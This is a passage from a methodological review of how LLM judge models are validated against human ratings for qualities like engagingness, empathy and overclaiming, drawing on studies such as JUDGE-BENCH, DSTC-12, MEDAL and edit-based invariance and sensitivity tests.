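A judge model can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing, so researchers usually defend a judge by comparing its scores with people's. They argue that because people's ratings measure engagingness, for example, and the judge's scores correlate with those ratings, the judge's scores also measure engagingness.

Many human evaluations never defined the aspect, which puts the first premise in doubt. Suppose half the raters take "engaging" to mean warm and half take it to mean inviting a response, and that these two qualities are uncorrelated in the replies and vary equally. A judge that scores only warmth will then have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the raters' average, and so will a judge that scores only whether a reply invites a response. Both judges look valid even though their scores are uncorrelated with each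 other, and a developer can't tell from the correlation with raters which quality either judge measures.

The argument has a gap even when people share a definition. If people's ratings have a correlation of *a* with the construct, and the judge's scores have a correlation of *b* with people's ratings, the judge's correlation with the construct can lie anywhere in this range:

a × b ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

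With *a* at 0.7 and *b* at 0.6, the range is −0.15 to 0.99. The low end would require the judge to share people's errors and little else, which could happen if both favoured long replies. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) warn that people and judge models may seem to agree because similar biases affect both.

### How disagreement flatters a judge

Researchers often call a judge good enough if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) show in *Beyond correlation* that this comparison can mislead when people disagree a lot. They grouped texts by how much the human raters agreed and calculated the judge's agreement with them for each group. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for coherence in SummEval, with Mistral Large 2 as the judge.

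| Summaries | Share of the data | Experts with one another | Judge with the experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| All three experts gave the same score | 12% | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| The experts gave three different scores | 21% | 0.19 | 0.55 |

Across all the summaries, the judge seems nearly as reliable as an expert, but it looks much better than the experts on summaries where they disagreed and much worse on those where they were unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern with other judges and on other tasks. They conclude that judges seem to reproduce the majority view in large part because human labels are noisy.

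In a simulation, random labels can appear to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other if enough texts are disputed. This is because when two people give a text different yes-or-no labels, a third label must match one of them, even if it is random.

But the contrast in the table partly comes from the method. The experts' 1.00 is the result of selecting summaries on which they agreed, and a fourth expert would surely have fallen short of it too. The judge also had an advantage on the disputed summaries, because it was compared with the experts' median, which is less noisy than any one expert's score.

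Some of the judge's failure on the unanimous summaries came from scoring too harshly and using too narrow a range. Mistral gave no summary a 1 and almost none a 5, while the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of them. Experts agree most at the ends of the scale, which Mistral rarely used. The Spearman correlation between Mistral's scores and the experts' median was 0.62 on the unanimous summaries and 0.57 on the disputed ones, so the judge could still put summaries in roughly the right order, but its scores matched the experts' scores poorly.

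Raters probably disagree about more texts when they have no shared definition, which makes "as good as a person" an easy standard for a judge model to meet. But their disagreement also lowers the highest correlation any judge could reach, so a low correlation with their ratings doesn't prove that a judge is bad.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for texts on which people agree. They also propose a measure that doesn't assume one correct score. It groups texts by people's median score, then compares the distribution of all the human scores in each group with that of the judge's scores. The result, a Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

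Suppose that, for texts with a median rating of 3, people gave 20% 2s, 60% 3s and 20% 4s. A judge that gave all these texts a 3 would match every median but have a divergence of 0.24, because its ratings wouldn't vary as people's did. Divergence is useful for preserving several readings of an aspect, but it can't distinguish a different reading from a careless answer. A few serious errors on individual texts also may not show in the total for a group of texts.

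### Overall quality and named aspects

Many papers don't check their judge model against human raters. To count those that do, Yang and colleagues used three language models to answer questions about how 14,171 papers from four conferences evaluated their texts. They took the majority answer to each question, and a fourth model checked the results against the papers.

Of 3,334 selected papers on text generation, 679 used judge models. Of these, 433 also used human evaluation, but only 254 (37% of the papers with judge models) compared the two. About three-quarters of the 179 papers that used both without comparing them had human and judge scores for at least one shared aspect, so they could probably have made the comparison.

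The count of 254 is approximate, because human annotators who checked a sample of 90 papers agreed with the language model 88.9% of the time on whether a paper made such a comparison. The model was much worse at collecting the correlations. It found an average of about four results per paper, compared with about 14 for people, because most of the tables were lost when the papers were converted from PDF. Yang and colleagues therefore took the correlations from 70 papers that people had annotated.

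In those papers, the median correlations for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4, and the correlations varied widely. The median for overall quality was moderately high. A high correlation for overall quality is therefore weak evidence that a judge can score a named aspect.

The lower correlations may not be due to errors by the judge models. Texts from recent models differ little in fluency, and people may agree with each other more about overall quality, as Mehri and Eskenazi's annotators did. The papers that reported on "coherence" may also have used the word in different senses.

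Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with human judgments, mostly using the instructions that the human raters had received. Some correlations with human ratings were strong, such as GPT-4o's 0.82 on the quality of reasoning about maths problems, but correlations for engagingness were consistently low across all the models they compared.

JUDGE-BENCH includes the Topical-Chat ratings on which Liu and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.63 for GPT-4's engagingness scores. GPT-4o's correlation averaged only 0.26 across the set's four graded qualities, while a single human rater's averaged 0.56 against the combined human ratings. The human figure is slightly inflated because the combined ratings include that rater's own. JUDGE-BENCH lists only 60 samples for Topical-Chat, and most of the correlations on that set were not statistically significant.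 Still, a single correlation does not prove that judges understand engagingness, because another prompt and sample would probably give a very different one.

### Empathy when people and judges answer different questions

The 2025 Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC-12), a research competition, included a contest for automatic evaluators of conversations. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the test set of 120 conversations between students and six chatbots. The students rated their own conversations on ten qualities. Contestants could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, and none beat the organizers' baseline, a prompted Llama-3-8B.

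The baseline's prompt often asked for something different from what the students had rated:

| Quality | Question for the students | Question for the baseline judge | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Did the partner have "genuine empathy"? | Does the chatbot demonstrate understanding and compassion? | 0.06 |
| Proactivity | Did replies move the conversation along different topics? | Does the chatbot anticipate the user's needs? | −0.02 |
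| Curiosity | How much did the chatbot try to get to know you? | Does it explore the topic or encourage deeper discussion? | 0.23 |
| Non-repetition | How repetitive was the chatbot? | Does it avoid unnecessary repetition? | 0.39 |
| Overall | How was the conversation? | Overall assessment of the chatbot | 0.38 |

A student who believes software can't feel anything could deny that a chatbot had genuine empathy and still find its replies understanding and compassionate. The judge's answer would then be right for the question it was given but wrong for the one the student was asked. In this table, the two highest correlations belong to the qualities with the closest wording. This is only suggestive, because the two questions about relevance were also similar and their correlation was only 0.23.

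The two teams' correlations for empathy were −0.08 and −0.12. The competition ranked entries by the average of their correlations, ignoring the signs. The organizers explain that, without consistent definitions, some contestants might have scored a quality in reverse. But under this rule, evaluators can also rank higher by consistently scoring texts opposite to the human raters. The baseline's official average was 0.17, but it would have been 0.12 with the signs included.

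In *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) wrote their own definition of empathy, based on sensitivity to the user's feelings, thoughts and experience, because they didn't have the human raters' instructions. Their classifier correlated with people's empathy ratings at 0.35 on the validation data and −0.17 on the test data. Under the competition's rule, −0.17 counted as better than the baseline's 0.06. The empathy scale had also changed, from 1–12 in the training data to 1–10 in the test data.

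Only one person rated each conversation, so nobody can calculate how well two people would have agreed. The near-zero correlations could come from weak judge models, mismatched questions, noisy ratings or all of these, so they are poor evidence about whether a strong model can recognize empathy.

A second benchmark, *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2025), removes the mismatch in wording by giving judge models the human annotators' guidelines word for word. The conversations were in six languages, between chatbots and language models playing users. Annotators marked whether the chatbot showed each of eight faults, including a lack of empathy, and rated the conversation overall from 1 to 5.

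The six judges' ratings of overall quality had Spearman correlations with human ratings of 0.30 to 0.47. For lack of empathy, Mendonça and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged conversations that have the fault with the share of faulty conversations that the judge flags. Even the best judges, including GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3, scored below 0.4.

The judges did much better at recognizing conversations without the fault, which is easy when the fault is rare. Suppose ten of 100 conversations lack empathy and a judge flags ten, only three of them correctly. Its F1 score is 0.30 for finding the fault and 0.92 for finding conversations without it.

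Noisy human labels don't fully explain the judges' poor results in MEDAL, because the human annotators matched each other clearly better than the judges matched them. In the four languages with two annotators, Krippendorff's alpha between annotators for a lack of empathy ranged from 0.39 to 0.54. In interviews, several annotators attributed the remaining disagreements to personal opinion. GPT-4.1 had helped select conversations with faults, so the sample overrepresented faults it could detect, yet it still struggled to match the annotators.

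### Components that people can point to

Judges did better when researchers divided empathy into components. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three communication experts, crowd workers and three language models on 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. The evaluators rated 21 components from four frameworks, including EPITOME.

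The table shows agreement on eight components, measured with a kappa statistic that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The first column of numbers gives the median kappa across the three pairs of experts. The other two compare the experts' median rating with the ratings from Gemini 2.5 Pro and from the crowd workers.

| Component | What evaluators had to judge | Between experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
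|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | How much practical support the reply gives | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations | Whether it tries to explore the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration | How far the supporter asks questions and invites more detail | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Cared for | Whether it would make the person feel cared for | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
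| Empathy as one score | Whether it shows an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions | How far the supporter dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding | How far the supporter paraphrases to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Interpretations | Whether it communicates an understanding of the person | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

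Experts agreed most about advice and questions, which an evaluator can point to in the text. They agreed less about whether a reply showed understanding, which takes more interpretation. Across the 21 components, Gemini's agreement with the experts tended to be higher where the experts agreed more with one another (a correlation of 0.67).

This supports writing criteria in terms of visible behaviour, but the components came from frameworks that used different scales and conversations, so clarity may not be the only reason agreement differed. Plain questions don't guarantee agreement either. Experts' median agreement on whether replies were easy to understand and used accurate language was only 0.28, lower than for empathy rated as a single score.

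High agreement on several aspects also doesn't show that they are distinct. The experts agreed fairly well on whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated or accepted, but their answers were so similar across the three questions that Kumar and colleagues doubt the value of separating them. A judge model that matched the experts on all three might have learned only one general reaction to the reply.

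Gemini's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, slightly above the experts' 0.58 with each other. As in Elangovan and colleagues' comparison, Gemini was measured against a combined rating, while each expert was measured against another individual expert, so the higher figure does not show that Gemini judges empathy better than an expert does. The gap between the two agreement figures was largest on interpretations, one of the components on which the experts agreed least.

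The crowd workers disagreed with the experts much more and gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 components. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different..." The experts considered this dismissive. One of four crowd workers agreed, but the others marked the same words as validating the person's emotions, encouraging elaboration and demonstrating understanding.

The experts aren't necessarily the right standard, however. For six components of perceived empathy, the people who had asked for support also reported how the reply made them feel. Crowd workers' ratings matched these reports better than the experts' did (median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11). A judge should match the experts if empathy means following a theory of good communication, but matching them could be a fault if empathy means making the recipient feel understood. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowd's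 and recipients' ratings may match only because both groups rated generously.

Bavaresco and colleagues found that all their models agreed more with non-experts than with experts on graded ratings, the opposite of Kumar and colleagues' result for empathy. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the tasks and models differed, but agreement with human raters means little unless a paper specifies who the raters were.

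### When GPT-4 supplies the human side

Some tests of judge models don't compare them with people. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) tested 30 models on 12 dialogue datasets. Many of the datasets lacked ratings for some aspects, so they used GPT-4 to supply the missing scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. The prompt listed aspects such as coherence and engagingness without defining any of them.

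GPT-4 supplied the engagingness labels for five of the six datasets of whole conversations, and the interestingness labels for three of the six datasets of single replies. One of those five conversation datasets contains conversations from See and colleagues' experiment, whose participants had rated how much they enjoyed talking to the chatbot.

Testing another judge against GPT-4's labels is circular, because the test is supposed to show whether a language model reads "engaging" as people do, and using these labels assumes that GPT-4 does. A judge will score well if it shares GPT-4's habits and lose marks wherever it differs from GPT-4, even if its reading is closer to people's. GPT-4 rated each text five times to imitate a group of crowd workers, but repeated answers from one model show only how consistent that model is.

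Zhang and colleagues also report correlations on human labels alone, which makes a rough check possible:

| Judge and aspect | Human and GPT-4 labels | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, engagingness | 0.705 | 0.647 |
| PaLM 2, engagingness | 0.674 | 0.633 |
| GPT-3.5, interestingness | 0.518 | 0.446 |
| PaLM 2, interestingness | 0.454 | 0.343 |

All four correlations are lower without GPT-4's labels, as one would expect if judge models resemble each other more than people. But removing those labels also removes whole datasets, leaving only one for engagingness, with 125 conversations. The removed datasets may have been easier, which could explain part of the difference.

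Zhang and colleagues offer a reasonable defence of using GPT-4's labels. On datasets with human labels for every aspect, they ranked the judges once by agreement with GPT-4 and once by agreement with people. The two rankings correlated at 0.90 for engagingness and 0.89 for interestingness. GPT-4's labels may therefore be adequate for choosing between judges on similar conversations, but they can't show how well the chosen judge agrees with people on the datasets that lack human labels.

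The same study suggests that a judge can correlate relatively well with human ratings without reliably lowering its scores for worse conversations. Zhang and colleagues made conversations worse by, for example, inserting generic remarks, repeating what someone had said, or adding a contradiction. GPT-3.5 had the highest correlation for engagingness on the mixed labels, but its engagingness score fell by a set amount for only 7.5% to 14.5% of these edits, depending on the type.

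### Does the judge notice what changed?

Editing texts makes it possible to test a judge without relying on a correlation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid judge has to pass two tests. It should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the construct alone, and change its verdict when an edit changes the construct. They measure both as probabilities:

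invariance = P(same verdict after an irrelevant edit)

sensitivity = P(different verdict after a relevant edit)

A judge can get perfect invariance by giving every text a 3, or perfect sensitivity by changing its verdict after any edit. Neither requires understanding the text, and each leaves the judge with none of the other property. One figure therefore means little without the other, and an average of the two would hide the failure.

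Their construct is overclaiming in science, meaning that a claim goes further than its evidence. Suppose a study supports the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin. Changing "one river basin" to "all basins" increases the claim's scope, while changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves" increases its strength. Irrelevant edits change features such as clause order or formatting. Human annotators decided whether each edit changed the correct verdict and in which direction, and their agreement had to be at least 0.75. They were used so that the correct answer would not depend on a model's judgment.

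The seven judges gave graded scores, and Chen and colleagues set the cut-offs between verdicts, which let them compare the judges at a similar level of invariance, at least 0.90. At that level, average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity only 0.319. Relevant edits changed the judges' verdicts about six times as often as irrelevant ones did, so the judges could detect some overclaiming, but they missed about two-thirds of the relevant edits. All seven detected changes in scope more often than changes in strength, by an average of 12 percentage points.

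A judge model could agree well with existing human labels without assessing the quality it is supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only the surface form of two competing answers, and these reproduced 55% to 67% of the human labels in five public datasets. On MT-Bench, a set of human votes between chatbots' answers, they matched 67.4%.

The figure of 0.319 can't be applied to engagingness. People can usually tell whether a claim exceeds its evidence by comparing the two on the page. A similar test for engagingness would first need a definition, because the definition determines which edits are relevant. For the earlier cream reply, "Don't worry, I only give a little bit as a treat," the table gives the changes one would expect under two meanings of "engaging".

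| Edit | If engaging means giving the other speaker something to respond to | If engaging means warm |
|---|---|---|
| Add "She once stole a whole carton." | Score should rise | No change |
| Add "It really is only a little bit." | No change | No change |
| Delete "Don't worry" | No change | Score should fall |
| Change "a little bit" to "a small amount" | No change | No change |

The second edit controls for length, because the first also makes the reply longer. A judge that simply scores longer replies higher would raise its score after either edit.

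People would then have to confirm the expected changes, using the same definition as the judge. If engagingness depends on the reader's reaction, they would also need to know who the reader is. They would not agree enough on some edits. Dropping those edits would keep the test fair but leave only the clear cases, so a good result would be weak evidence of how the judge handles disputed ones. The number of dropped edits would also be worth publishing, as a measure of how much the definition leaves open.

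Researchers could also give a judge the same edits with only the word "engagingness", undefined, in the prompt. There would be no correct answers, but the pattern of score changes would suggest how the judge had interpreted the word. If the score rises for the edit with the stolen carton but stays the same when "Don't worry" is removed, the judge is probably not measuring warmth, even if its scores correlate well with those of raters who were measuring it.
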